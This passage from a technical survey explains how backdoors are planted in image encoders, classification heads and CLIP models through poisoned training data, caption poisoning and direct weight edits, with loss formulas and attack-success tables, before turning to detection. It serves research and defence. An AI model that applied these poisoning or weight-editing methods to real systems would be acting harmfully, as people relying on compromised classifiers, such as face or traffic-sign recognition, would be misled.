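- L₀ = −average of s(f′(T(x)), f′(r)): triggered pictures should get features like those of the reference image.
- L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r)): the reference image should keep the features that the clean encoder gave it.
- L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x)): clean pictures should keep their features too.

Here s is cosine similarity, and the minus signs mean that a lower loss corresponds to a higher similarity. If training succeeds on the first two losses, f′(T(x)) is close to f′(r), which is close to f(r). If it also succeeds on L₂, f′(x) is close to f(x). The shift that the trigger causes is then roughly

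d = f′(T(x)) − f′(x) ≈ f(r) − f(x)

at least in direction, since cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. Ji and colleagues aimed for the same kind of shift with their programmable trigger, but BadEncoder fixes the destination in advance. A head that assigns the reference image to the target class should do the same with triggered pictures.

In the main experiments, Jia and colleagues pretrained ResNet18 encoders, planted the backdoor, and trained heads with two hidden layers on new tasks. They also attacked two published encoders, one that Google pretrained on ImageNet and CLIP's image encoder. The new tasks were STL10 (ten classes of objects and animals), GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs) and SVHN (house-number digits).

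| Encoder | New task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| ResNet18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| ResNet18, pretrained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
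| Google's ImageNet encoder | STL10 | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | GTSRB | 5.47% | 98.93% | 76.53% | 78.42% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |

The baseline on STL10 is about what a trigger with no effect would achieve. The baseline on SVHN is much higher, which Jia and colleagues attribute to choosing the most common digit as the target, but the backdoor still accounts for most of the ASR there. A user would not notice the backdoor from clean accuracy, which barely changed on STL10 and rose by more than ten percentage points on SVHN. The additional training may have happened to improve the encoder's features for SVHN's noisy pictures.

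The trigger was a conspicuous white square that covered about a tenth of each small image and a twentieth of each of the larger ones used with the published encoders. Later attacks such as INACTIVE have taken a similar approach with much fainter triggers.

CLIP can also classify images without a trained head (zero-shot classification), and BadEncoder's ASR in that setting was above 99.8% on all three tasks. Only the STL10 result means much, because the clean zero-shot classifier's accuracy was too low for practical use on the other two tasks, at 29.83% for traffic signs and 11.73% for house-number digits.

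Removing one loss at a time shows what each contributes. These tests used the CIFAR-10 encoder and STL10.

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L₀ (triggered pictures resemble the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ (the reference keeps its features) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ (clean pictures keep their features) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L₀, nothing trains the encoder to respond to the trigger, and the ASR is no better than with a clean encoder. Without L₁, the encoder still gives triggered pictures and the reference image similar features, but those features can drift away from the target class, which makes the attack unreliable. The result for L₂ is less obvious, since that loss exists only to protect clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that without it the head becomes so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference image, and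 it then puts the triggered pictures in the same wrong class.

The same dependence appeared in a test with three different pictures of trucks as the reference image, again on STL10.

| Reference image | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck 0 | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The victim's head recognised the first picture as a truck and misclassified the other two. The score of 0.23% is far below the 10% that a useless trigger would get, because one test picture in ten shows a truck. The trigger must therefore have made the head misclassify nearly all the genuine trucks as well. The encoder had probably moved the features of the triggered pictures to those of the reference image, as the adversary trained it to do, but the head had assigned that part of feature space to another class.

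An adversary who publishes an encoder can't check how a head that someone else trains will classify the reference image. Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image among several is enough. The last row of the table fits this conclusion, but it is a single test. Better encoders should also make heads less likely to misclassify a reference image. The head in this test misclassified nearly a quarter of clean images, whereas a head on Google's encoder misclassified fewer than 5%.

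The attack can work even when the adversary's unlabelled pictures have little in common with CIFAR-10 or any of the new tasks. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food, the ASR was still 98.15% on STL10 and 93.27% on traffic signs, although it fell to 84.80% on SVHN. One encoder can also carry backdoors for several tasks. With a separate trigger for each of the three tasks, the ASR was between 93.35% and 100%.

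### Poisoned pretraining data

In the attacks described so far, the adversary fully controls the encoder's weights. An adversary who can only add images to someone else's pretraining data has much less influence, but even an honest publisher may then distribute a backdoored encoder.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied this for models like CLIP, which have an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Training makes f(image) and g(caption) similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. The adversary adds the trigger to a variety of pictures and gives each one a caption that mentions the target class, such as "basketball". To fit these pairs, the model can learn to associate the trigger with basketball.

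The model can also fit the poisoned image-caption pairs by changing the text features and leaving the image features alone, which does not help the adversary. The adversary therefore uses many different captions. Changing the features of one trigger is then simpler than changing those of every caption, so training tends to alter the image encoder. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the same reason for using varied captions.

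Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. The trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the picture. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset, the ASR in zero-shot classification was about 50%, and clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. By their estimate, earlier clean-label attacks poisoned about 1% of the training data on average, a hundred times as much.

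The paper also reports a targeted poisoning attack in which three added pictures made the model misclassify one particular image in 40% of trials. Those pictures were 0.0001% of the dataset, a much smaller figure that should not be confused with the rate needed to plant a backdoor.

Poisoning at 0.01% had a large effect on the image encoder. The features of two unrelated pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 if both carried the trigger, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. Carlini and Terzis used this similarity instead of the ASR in later tests, because measuring the ASR reliably had already taken about 10,000 hours of GPU time. With 300 poisoned pictures, the effect was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pictures. With 75, it weakened in datasets of more than a million. So up to this size, the number of poisoned pictures seems to matter more than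 their share. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million always did.

Carlini and Terzis briefly report that, after a backdoor attack, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a linear probe on the same encoder was not. With targeted poisoning, the linear probe failed exactly when the zero-shot classifier did. They leave the explanation for this difference to future work. One possible explanation is that the backdoor attack moves the vectors of triggered pictures towards the text vectors of the target class, which the zero-shot classifier uses as its weights. A linear probe learns its weights from clean pictures, and these weights may point in a somewhat different direction from the text vectors.

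The experiment assumes an adversary who supplies the pictures and writes the captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* argues that poisoned examples are easy to get into uncurated datasets of this kind, unlike the curated ones used for supervised learning. However, an adversary who buys expired web domains controls only the pictures.

### Backbones reused through visual prompts

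Some users adapt a pretrained classifier without training any of its weights, not even a new head. They learn a visual prompt, which is a pattern of pixel values, often a border, that they add to every picture. The traffic-sign firm could take a network that recognises the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, decide that its first three outputs will stand for stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and learn a border that makes the network return the right one. The new classifier is

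h(f(g(x)))

where g adds the border, f is the frozen network (the backbone, including its original head), and h translates the old classes into the new ones.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, planted a backdoor in f that a user activates by learning a prompt. The difficulty for the adversary is that f has to work with a prompt that the user hasn't made yet. The adversary therefore alternates between two steps. In one, they keep f fixed and learn a prompt of their own, as the user later will. In the other, they keep that prompt fixed and train f to minimise

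ℓ = γ·ℓ_trigger + β·ℓ_clean + α·ℓ_pretraining

The three losses cover triggered pictures labelled as the target class, clean pictures from the new task (ℓ_clean), and pictures from the original pretraining data (ℓ_pretraining). As in BadEncoder, each has a separate purpose. When Yang and colleagues left out ℓ_pretraining in a test with a ResNet18 backbone, the backbone's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 5.78%. When they left out ℓ_clean, accuracy on the new task fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

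The table gives their results for a ResNet50 backbone. EuroSAT is a set of satellite pictures in ten classes of land use.

| New task | ASR, clean backbone | ASR, backdoored backbone | Clean accuracy, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, backdoored backbone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44% | 98.66% | 51.58% | 91.04% |
| SVHN | 22.96% | 99.19% | 57.91% | 93.16% |
| EuroSAT | 10.68% | 96.92% | 75.68% | 95.48% |

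The rise in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 52% to 91%, reflects the adversary's access to data from the user's task. Yang and colleagues split each dataset's training images in half, giving one half to the adversary and the other to the user, so the backbone had already learned the task before the user received it. A user might notice, however, that the backbone's accuracy on ImageNet was about 72%, compared with 76.15% for a clean ResNet50.

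They then made the adversary's data less similar to the user's, this time with a ResNet18 backbone and CIFAR-10 as the new task. With pictures from STL10, which has mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but comes from a different source, the ASR was 97.64% and clean accuracy was 54.16%, about the same as with a clean backbone. With photographs of faces labelled by gender, the ASR was 79.26%, but clean accuracy fell to 11.50%. A user would reject a ten-class classifier this inaccurate, so in practice the attack failed. The form of the user's prompt mattered less. When the adversary prepared the backbone for a border and the user learned a square patch instead, the ASR was still 97.28%.

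Yang and colleagues claim that the backdoor stays inactive unless the picture carries both the trigger and a learned prompt. As evidence, they report that the ASR on ImageNet pictures without a prompt was 0.10%, the same as for a clean backbone. But this test removed the prompt and also changed the kind of picture. The adversary had trained the backbone to respond to the trigger on CIFAR-10 pictures, so the trigger might fail on ImageNet pictures for that reason alone. Testing triggered CIFAR-10 pictures without a prompt would separate the two explanations.

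### One backdoored CLIP model, several uses

Each of these attacks was tested mainly in the setting it was built for, but a published CLIP model has many uses. People can train a linear probe on its image features, compare images with class names, or search an image library with text queries. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five published attacks on one CLIP design, a vision transformer with OpenAI's pretrained weights, then varied how each backdoored model was used without changing the model itself.

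Three of the attacks had an ASR close to 100% when a classifier used the frozen image features: BadEncoder, the caption poisoning of Carlini and Terzis, and an attack by Liang and others that fits the trigger to both the image and text features of the target. In image–text retrieval, their backdoors brought up the adversary's target in 0.01% of cases. Some of this gap may come from the measure, since reaching the top of a long list of candidates is harder than winning among ten classes.

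Xiang and colleagues combined encoders from clean and backdoored models to find out which part of the model carried the backdoor. The figures are the share of cases in which the model predicted the adversary's target class, in tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only the image encoder backdoored | Only the text encoder backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
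| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% |
| Liang and others | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% |
| Caption poisoning | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% |

The backdoor was entirely in the image encoder, even when poisoned captions had put it there. Anyone who trains a head on frozen image features reuses that encoder, so they could also inherit the backdoor.

The result for caption poisoning seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a linear probe can escape the backdoor, but the two experiments differed. Carlini and Terzis trained small models from scratch and reached an ASR of only about 50% at their poisoning rate of 0.01%, while Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's weights and reproduced the attack at nearly full strength. A backdoor may have to be strong to reach linear probes as well as zero-shot classifiers, but neither study tested this.

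The other two attacks did not fit the pattern. ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons the text of captions, had no consistent effect in any of the uses tested. An attack by Bai and others relies on both a learned text prompt and an image trigger. When Xiang and colleagues removed either one, the share of images classified as the attack's target fell from 100% to about 10%. Yet they also report full success when a classifier reuses the model's image features, which is hard to reconcile with the need for a text prompt, and they do not discuss the conflict.

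Xiang and colleagues then built their own attack, BadTextTower, which changes only the text encoder. When a query contained a hidden word, the model treated the query as one for the adversary's target in 99.1% of cases. The rate was 0.17% when they used only the image encoder, so a firm that trains its own head on the image features would not inherit this backdoor. The audit covers one model design and mostly one small dataset, and Xiang and colleagues call it representative rather than exhaustive.

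### What the adversary must know about the new task

None of these adversaries needs the user's training images or access to the user's training run, but they differ in how much they have to guess. The table includes Ji and colleagues' programmable trigger for comparison.

| Attack | What the adversary changes | What they must know or have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets with a new head | The encoder, through the original training data | A task related to the user's. They can't choose the resulting class |
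| Latent Backdoor | The encoder's weights | The target class, at least one picture of it, pictures of similar classes, and which layers the user will freeze |
| Programmable trigger | The encoder's weights | A picture of the desired class, but only when they use the backdoor |
| BadEncoder | The encoder's weights | The target class and a reference image that the user's head will classify correctly |
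| Caption poisoning | A small share of the pretraining pictures and their captions | The target class and captions that describe it |
| BadBone | The weights of the whole backbone | Labelled pictures that resemble the user's, and the list of classes |

BadBone probably also requires the adversary to know which backbone output the user will assign to each new class. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backbone with STL10 images, they reordered the classes to match CIFAR-10's numbering. They don't report a test in which the user chose a different assignment.

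The other attacks mainly require a target class that an outsider can name and photograph, such as stop signs, trucks or politicians. An adversary can plant several such backdoors in one encoder without knowing who will download it. A factory that sorts its products into its own defect categories is harder to attack this way, because an outsider would have neither the list of classes nor a suitable reference image. The programmable trigger partly avoids this problem because the adversary can wait until they have seen the product, but it succeeded much less often.

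## Can the head be backdoored when the encoder is clean and frozen?

Suppose the traffic-sign firm has good reason to trust its encoder and keeps the weights frozen. An adversary can still attack the head in two ways. If the firm trains the head itself, the adversary can slip poisoned photographs into the training set. A contractor who supplies the head, or an intruder who can write to the file that stores it, can change its weights directly.

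Either way, the adversary has to work with the encoder's existing response to the trigger. By the flip condition, the target class t overtakes the true class c when

(w_t − w_c)·d > margin

The adversary can influence the weights w_t and w_c and choose the trigger, but the clean encoder determines the shift d for a given trigger.

### How much room the encoder leaves

An attacker who edits the head directly can add a vector u to the target class's weights. If z is the feature vector of an ordinary picture and d is the change the trigger makes to it, this raises the target's score by u·z without the trigger and by u·z + u·d with it. The backdoor works without harming clean accuracy if u·d is larger than the usual margin while u·z stays well below it. The trigger therefore has to move the features further in some direction than ordinary pictures vary along it.

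In the earlier example with three features, the stop sign had a margin of 1.5 and the third feature was zero for ordinary pictures. Suppose the third feature instead varies between 0 and 0.3 for ordinary pictures. If the trigger raises it by 1, the adversary can give the feature a weight of 2 in the speed-limit score. That score then rises by at most 0.6 for ordinary stop signs, which keep their label, and by at least 2 for triggered ones, which flip. But if the trigger raises the feature by only 0.2, the adversary needs a weight above 7.5 to flip every triggered stop sign. The score would then rise by more than 2 for some ordinary stop signs, which would flip as well, so the firm would see its clean accuracy fall.

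Poisoned training pictures can't get around this limit, because an adversary with write access could enter any weights that training might find. Poisoning also depends on training to find a suitable direction from examples, which is fairly easy with a dirty-label attack. A triggered stop sign labelled "speed limit" has the features z + d, and the head can fit it by giving the target more weight along d. A triggered speed-limit sign with its correct label is much less useful to the adversary, because the head already classifies it correctly from its other features and training on it changes the weight along d very little.

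### Visible triggers in the training pictures

In their experiments on trigger size and poisoning rate, Abad and colleagues froze all of ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet except the last fully connected layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features at many points inside the encoder. The encoders were therefore not strictly frozen, and the high attack success rates (ASRs) on these models may partly reflect changes inside the encoder.

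AlexNet has no batch-normalisation layers. When Abad and colleagues trained only its last layer, the ASR was nearly zero. They then used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to test unfreezing its parameters step by step, starting from the output. According to the paper, the network began to learn the backdoor once all three fully connected layers were unfrozen.

The paper also places the jump in ASR at the seventh parameter, which does not quite fit. In the standard AlexNet, each layer has two sets of parameters (weights and biases), and five convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones. The seventh set would then belong to the fourth convolutional layer, so part of the encoder would already have been trainable. This reading is plausible because, in the paper's other results, most attacks on AlexNet still failed to reach a high ASR when the convolutional layers were frozen and all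 three fully connected layers were trainable.

On Tiny ImageNet, Abad and colleagues had to unfreeze a few convolutional layers to make the backdoor more effective. This lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy from about 46% to about 22%. They suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random features during training, help explain its resistance to the backdoor, but say they are not certain.

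A comparison in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind INACTIVE) separates the encoder from the head more cleanly. It starts with clean ResNet-18 networks and runs three published attacks on them, first with every layer trainable and then with only the last layer trainable. One attack, called Data-Efficient, selects the training pictures that are most useful to poison. The table gives the ASR.

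| Dataset | BadNets, all layers | BadNets, last layer | WaNet, all layers | WaNet, last layer | Data-Efficient, all layers | Data-Efficient, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 36% | 99% | 10% | 100% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 14% | 99% | 14% | 99% | 24% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95% | 35% | 98% | 8% | 100% | 52% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98% | 2% | 99% | 53% | 99% | 66% |

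With ten classes, a trigger that does nothing can still score about 10%, so WaNet's warp had almost no effect through the last layer alone on the first two datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks normally rely on the encoder to group triggered pictures together in feature space, which a frozen encoder never learns to do. Freezing the encoder gives only partial protection, since on Tiny ImageNet two of the three attacks still worked on more than half of the pictures.

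When only the last layer or two is trained, some fixed triggers, such as Chen and colleagues' random noise and Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses, work much better than others. Both cover much of the face and probably cause a large shift in features that a face encoder uses. A small square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture tends to affect an encoder's features less, especially if the encoder has only learned to separate ten kinds of object.

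An adversary can look for a trigger that suits the encoder. *Let's Focus* (2024) does this in federated transfer learning, where a server first trains the encoder and the participants then jointly train only the classification layers. A dishonest participant can poison its own data but can't change the encoder. According to the paper, existing attacks with static triggers are ineffective in this setting because the triggers introduce features that the encoder hasn't learned. Its own attack uses explainability methods, which estimate how much each part of an image matters to a prediction, to place the trigger over features that the encoder can detect.

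### Poisoned pictures that do not contain the trigger

A clean-label attack needs correctly labelled pictures that still train the head to respond to d. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash made such pictures in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) by exploiting the difference between what people see in a picture and the features the encoder extracts from it.

Their adversary takes a picture t of the target class and a picture s̃ of another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. They then search for a new picture z that minimises

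‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of z further than ε from t

Here f is the encoder, z is a picture, not a feature vector, and ε is a small limit on the change to each pixel. To a person, z looks like the target class, so its label seems correct. But the encoder gives z features close to those of a source picture with the trigger. When the victim trains a head on z, the head learns to assign that part of feature space to the target class, even though no training picture contains the trigger. The adversary pastes the trigger onto a picture only when using the backdoor.

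A single poisoned picture would cover only one source picture with the trigger in one place. So Saha and colleagues made many poisoned pictures together, changing the source pictures and trigger positions throughout the search. This spreads the poisoned pictures over the region of feature space where triggered source pictures tend to fall.

They tested the attack on AlexNet with every layer frozen except the last, using ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they trained the last layer to separate the source class from the target class, with 800 clean pictures of each. The trigger was a patch of random colours, placed at random, that covered 1.8% of the picture. A head trained without poisoned pictures still correctly classified 98.7% of the source pictures with the trigger, so the patch alone rarely changed a clean head's prediction.

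For comparison, Saha and colleagues also used mislabelled pictures with the patch visible, as in BadNets. They report accuracy on triggered source pictures. With only two classes, every misclassified source picture is assigned to the target class, so subtracting this accuracy from 100% gives the ASR in the table.

| Poisoned pictures | ASR, visible patch and wrong label | ASR, hidden trigger and correct label | Clean accuracy |
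| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% | 98.2% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% | 97.6% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 96.1% |

Hiding the trigger barely reduced the attack's success. The attack in the last row requires a lot of poison, however, since the 400 added pictures make up a third of the target class. With 100 poisoned pictures, the ASR rose from 37.0% for a patch covering 0.4% of the picture to 88.2% for one covering 7.2%. Saha and colleagues note that a large patch may also cover the object itself.

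Saha and colleagues succeeded with visible patches, whereas those of Abad and colleagues failed on the same network when only its last layer was trainable. Saha and colleagues used a patch about 13% as wide as the picture, compared with at most 8% in the other study. Their patches also had several colours, they poisoned a larger share of the data, and the head had to separate only two classes. These conditions all favour the adversary, but neither study shows which matters most.

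With more classes, the results depend on how many source classes the adversary attacks. Saha and colleagues trained a last layer for 20 ImageNet classes and added 400 poisoned pictures to the target class. The ASR was 69.3% with one source class and 30.7% with all 19 other classes as sources, compared with 5% for random guessing. Triggered pictures from 19 classes are spread too widely through feature space for a few hundred poisoned pictures to cover. In a head for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a single-source attack reached an ASR of 36.0% with 400 poisoned pictures and 63.4% with 1,000.

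### When freezing helps the adversary

The hidden-trigger attack depends on the adversary knowing how the encoder will turn a picture into features. The adversary can know this in advance if the encoder is public and the user leaves it frozen. If the user retrains some layers, the features can change, and those of a poisoned picture may no longer resemble those of a triggered stop sign.

Saha and colleagues fitted the poisoned pictures to the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The ASR was 49.6% when the victim trained only the final layer, and 35.4% when the victim trained all three fully connected layers from scratch. Abad and colleagues found the opposite on AlexNet, where their backdoor worked better with more trainable layers. Their training pictures contained the trigger, so every additional layer could help the network learn to recognise it. A hidden-trigger attack like Saha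 and colleagues' has no trigger in the training pictures and relies on a fit that further training can spoil.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hidden-trigger attack is ineffective on networks trained from scratch, and presents an attack that works on them. The adversary uses gradient matching, altering correctly labelled pictures so that training on them changes the weights in roughly the same direction as training towards the backdoor would. The adversary also retrains their own model while preparing the pictures, so the attack doesn't depend on one fixed set of features.

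Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, compared the two approaches using real objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that others had pretrained on faces. The adversary altered 10% of the target person's training pictures, and none of those pictures contained the accessory. The table gives the ASR with sunglasses as the trigger for five pairs of people, at the larger of two limits on pixel changes.

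| Source and target person | Feature matching (the method of Saha and colleagues) | Gradient matching (the method of Souri and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 7 | 86.9% | 100% |
| 2 and 0 | 0% | 99.4% |
| 4 and 3 | 12.8% | 98.6% |
| 6 and 8 | 22.9% | 98.3% |
| 9 and 5 | 30.4% | 97.8% |

Feature matching mostly failed on these fine-tuned networks, as expected if it needs a fixed encoder. But Dao and colleagues did not train linear probes on the same pictures, so their results don't measure how much freezing the encoder would have helped the attack. The trigger also made a large difference. In a second task, where a tennis ball was supposed to make the network classify a cat as another animal, feature matching had almost no effect and gradient matching reached 10% to 36%.

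In one study, the attack's success depended heavily on knowing the victim's encoder. Feature matching reached an ASR of 92.0% when the adversary and the victim both used ResNet-50, but 6.3% when the victim used VGG16 and 0.3% when the victim used Inception-ResNet. In another study, the poisoned images transferred much better, with an ASR of 98.1% on VGG16. Users who don't reveal their encoder may therefore be somewhat safer, but they can't count on it.

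The first pair in the table stands out because, even without poisoning, the network mistook the source person for the target in 26% of the pictures with sunglasses. Most of the target's training pictures showed black eyeglasses, whose features are probably similar to those of sunglasses. When Dao and colleagues added 12 correctly labelled pictures of the target person in sunglasses, the ASR rose to 75%. Here the shift d already points towards features that a clean head associates with the target, so the adversary only has to strengthen that association. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned their network, but a head on a frozen encoder could learn the same association.

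### Editing the weights in face recognition

An adversary who can edit the weights doesn't need poisoned pictures. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed that such an edit can be simple. They studied systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. These systems have no head with a fixed list of classes. They compute a feature vector for each photograph and accept the pair as a match if the angle between the vectors is small enough.

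The edit removes one direction from the feature space. If u is a list of numbers of length 1, the new feature vector is

P(z) = z − (z·u)·u

This operation is called a projection. The encoder's last layer is linear, so the adversary can multiply that layer's weights by the projection without adding a layer or running any training. The adversary needs only some photographs of the people they want to affect.

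To prevent the system from recognising one person, the adversary sets u to the direction of that person's average feature vector. Suppose two photographs of her have the features (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). These vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. After the edit removes the first feature, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) remain, with a similarity of zero, and the system treats them as different people. Other people's vectors change little, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they have only a small component along u.

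To make two people match, the adversary uses a projection to remove the difference between their average vectors. If the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0). Zehavi and colleagues also stretch the space along the shared direction, because the projection alone can leave the merged group too spread out to count as one person.

The tests used FaceNet, a face encoder with 512 features, with two sets of pretrained weights and two test datasets. After the first kind of edit, the system rejected 97.4% to 99.5% of the photograph pairs of the chosen person. After the second, it matched 94.8% of the pairs of different people in the best setting and 67.5% in the worst. Accuracy on everyone else changed by at most 0.19 percentage points. Making ten edits of the first kind in one model lowered that accuracy from 99.35% to 98.87%, and each edit still worked more than 96% of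 the time.

Strictly, this is an attack on the encoder, since the edited layer produces the feature vectors. A firm that keeps its own trusted copy of the encoder would not be exposed to it. The attack also needs no added trigger, because the chosen person's ordinary face activates the backdoor.

The same arithmetic applies to a linear head. Since w_c·P(z) = P(w_c)·z, removing a direction from the head's weights has the same effect on the scores as removing it from the features. But the edit would be much easier to notice in a classifier with a fixed list of classes. If it made the head confuse stop signs with speed-limit signs, the firm would notice immediately during validation, because its validation pictures include both classes. In a face-matching system, the damage can go unnoticed because the test photographs usually don't include the people the adversary chose.

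### The mode-mixture attack on the last layer

Zhang and colleagues applied Zehavi and colleagues' idea of editing only the last layer to ordinary image classifiers. Their adversary has the clean model and all its training data. The adversary computes the feature vectors of the training images and looks for mode mixtures, which are points between two classes in feature space. The adversary then labels some of these points as the target class and retrains the last layer on them, together with the ordinary features. This extends the target class's region towards the other classes.

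To use the backdoor, the adversary takes a picture x and searches for a faint change p that brings its features close to a mixture point m:

minimise ‖m − f(x + p)‖², with no pixel changed by more than ε

The attack requires access to the encoder's weights and to the image file, because the adversary has to compute a new change for every picture instead of printing or pasting a fixed pattern.

In the experiments restricted to the last layer, where BadNets and WaNet mostly failed, this attack had an ASR of 99% on digits, 100% on CIFAR-10, 99% on traffic signs and 94% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 99%, 95%, 98% and 65%, respectively, at least as high as with the other attacks under the same restriction. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights changed.

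The comparison favours the new attack because its adversary fits each picture to the encoder, while the patch and the warp are not adapted to it. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the success comes from the altered head, because an attacker who can use the encoder's weights to search for faint changes can usually fool a clean classifier too, with ordinary adversarial examples.

The geometry makes this a serious doubt. The mixture points that Zhang and colleagues used to label the training features lie closer to the other classes, but those they used for the attack itself lie halfway between the target and another class. Take a stop sign with the features (2, 0.5, 0) and a speed-limit sign with the features (0.5, 2, 0). The point halfway between them is (1.25, 1.25, 0), where the unaltered head in the earlier example gives both classes the same score. In general, the clean head's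 preference for class c over the target at the midpoint is

½·(lead of c at the first picture − lead of t at the second)

If the two leads are about equal on average, an unaltered linear head might already assign around half of these points to the target, ignoring cases where a third class wins. Altering the head would then explain only part of the ASR.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how the clean head classifies the triggered pictures, a result that would settle the matter. The closest evidence is a test of how much the adversary has to change the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the change was 1.28 when the adversary aimed at mixture points and 2.90 when it aimed at the features of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 6.03 and 16.80. The backdoor may therefore allow fainter changes. But an ordinary adversarial attack needs only to cross the boundary of the target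 class, not to imitate its typical features, so it should need smaller changes than 2.90 and 16.80, and the real reduction from the backdoor could be small.

### Text vectors as a head

CLIP offers a close parallel to an altered head, because its text vectors serve as the class weights w_c. In prompt learning, the user freezes both the image encoder and the text encoder and trains a short list of numbers that goes in front of every class name, in place of words such as "a photo of a". The text encoder turns each combination into a new text vector:

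score of class c = s(f(x), g(prompt, name of c))

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder and s is cosine similarity. Changing the prompt alters the weights of all the classes but leaves both encoders as their publisher released them. Someone who supplies a tuned prompt is therefore in much the same position as a contractor who supplies a head.

The adversary has less freedom than with an ordinary head, because all classes usually share one prompt and they can't set w_t separately. BadCLIP, the 2024 attack by Bai and colleagues, compensates by training the image trigger together with the prompt. The prompt also depends on the picture, so the trigger can change the text vectors as well as z. With a linear probe, the trigger can change only z, because the weights are the same for every picture.

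In Xiang and colleagues' reproduction, the attack failed when they removed either the trigger or the prompt. The trigger's shift d was too small to flip the prediction when the text vectors were clean, and the altered text vectors had little effect without the trigger. So an unchanged image encoder is no evidence that a CLIP classifier is clean, unless the user also knows where the prompt came from.

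### How far a trusted encoder limits the adversary

If the firm takes its own photographs and trains its own head on a trusted encoder, none of these attacks is possible. If outsiders supply the photographs, an adversary can poison them but cannot teach the frozen encoder a new trigger. In practice this rules out many small patches and faint warps, and pushes the adversary towards larger objects, stronger blends or a bigger share of the training data. A head from a contractor carries more risk, because the contractor can set its weights without leaving poisoned pictures for the firm to find.

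The limit is weaker if the encoder is public. Before contributing any photographs, the adversary can download the encoder, measure d for as many triggers as they like, and choose one that it already separates well from ordinary pictures.

It is uncertain how well this would work against current encoders. The poisoning experiments described here mostly used AlexNet, ResNet or VGG encoders, pretrained on labelled objects or faces, and none used a large self-supervised encoder such as DINOv3. Such an encoder learns from a much broader collection of images, so it might respond strongly to more objects, giving the adversary a wider choice of physical triggers. It is also trained to ignore many slight changes to an image, so faint digital triggers could be harder to use.

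## Can a backdoor be detected in the encoder, the head or the input?

A defender who has the training images can search them for poisoned examples, but one who downloaded an encoder usually has only its weights. Some tests check a whole model, and others check one image at a time. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models or triggered images that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

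### The training data

A defender with the training set can look for dirty-label poisoning by running all the images labeled as one class through the network and checking for feature vectors that differ from the rest.

Activation clustering splits each class's feature vectors into two groups, keeping the vectors within each group as close together as possible. A clean class usually splits into groups of similar size with no clear gap between them. Poisoned images tend to form a small, separate group, which the defender can inspect or delete.

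The spectral-signature method gives each image a score instead. The defender computes the average feature vector μ of the class, then finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the vectors vary most. The score is

score = ((z − μ)·v)²

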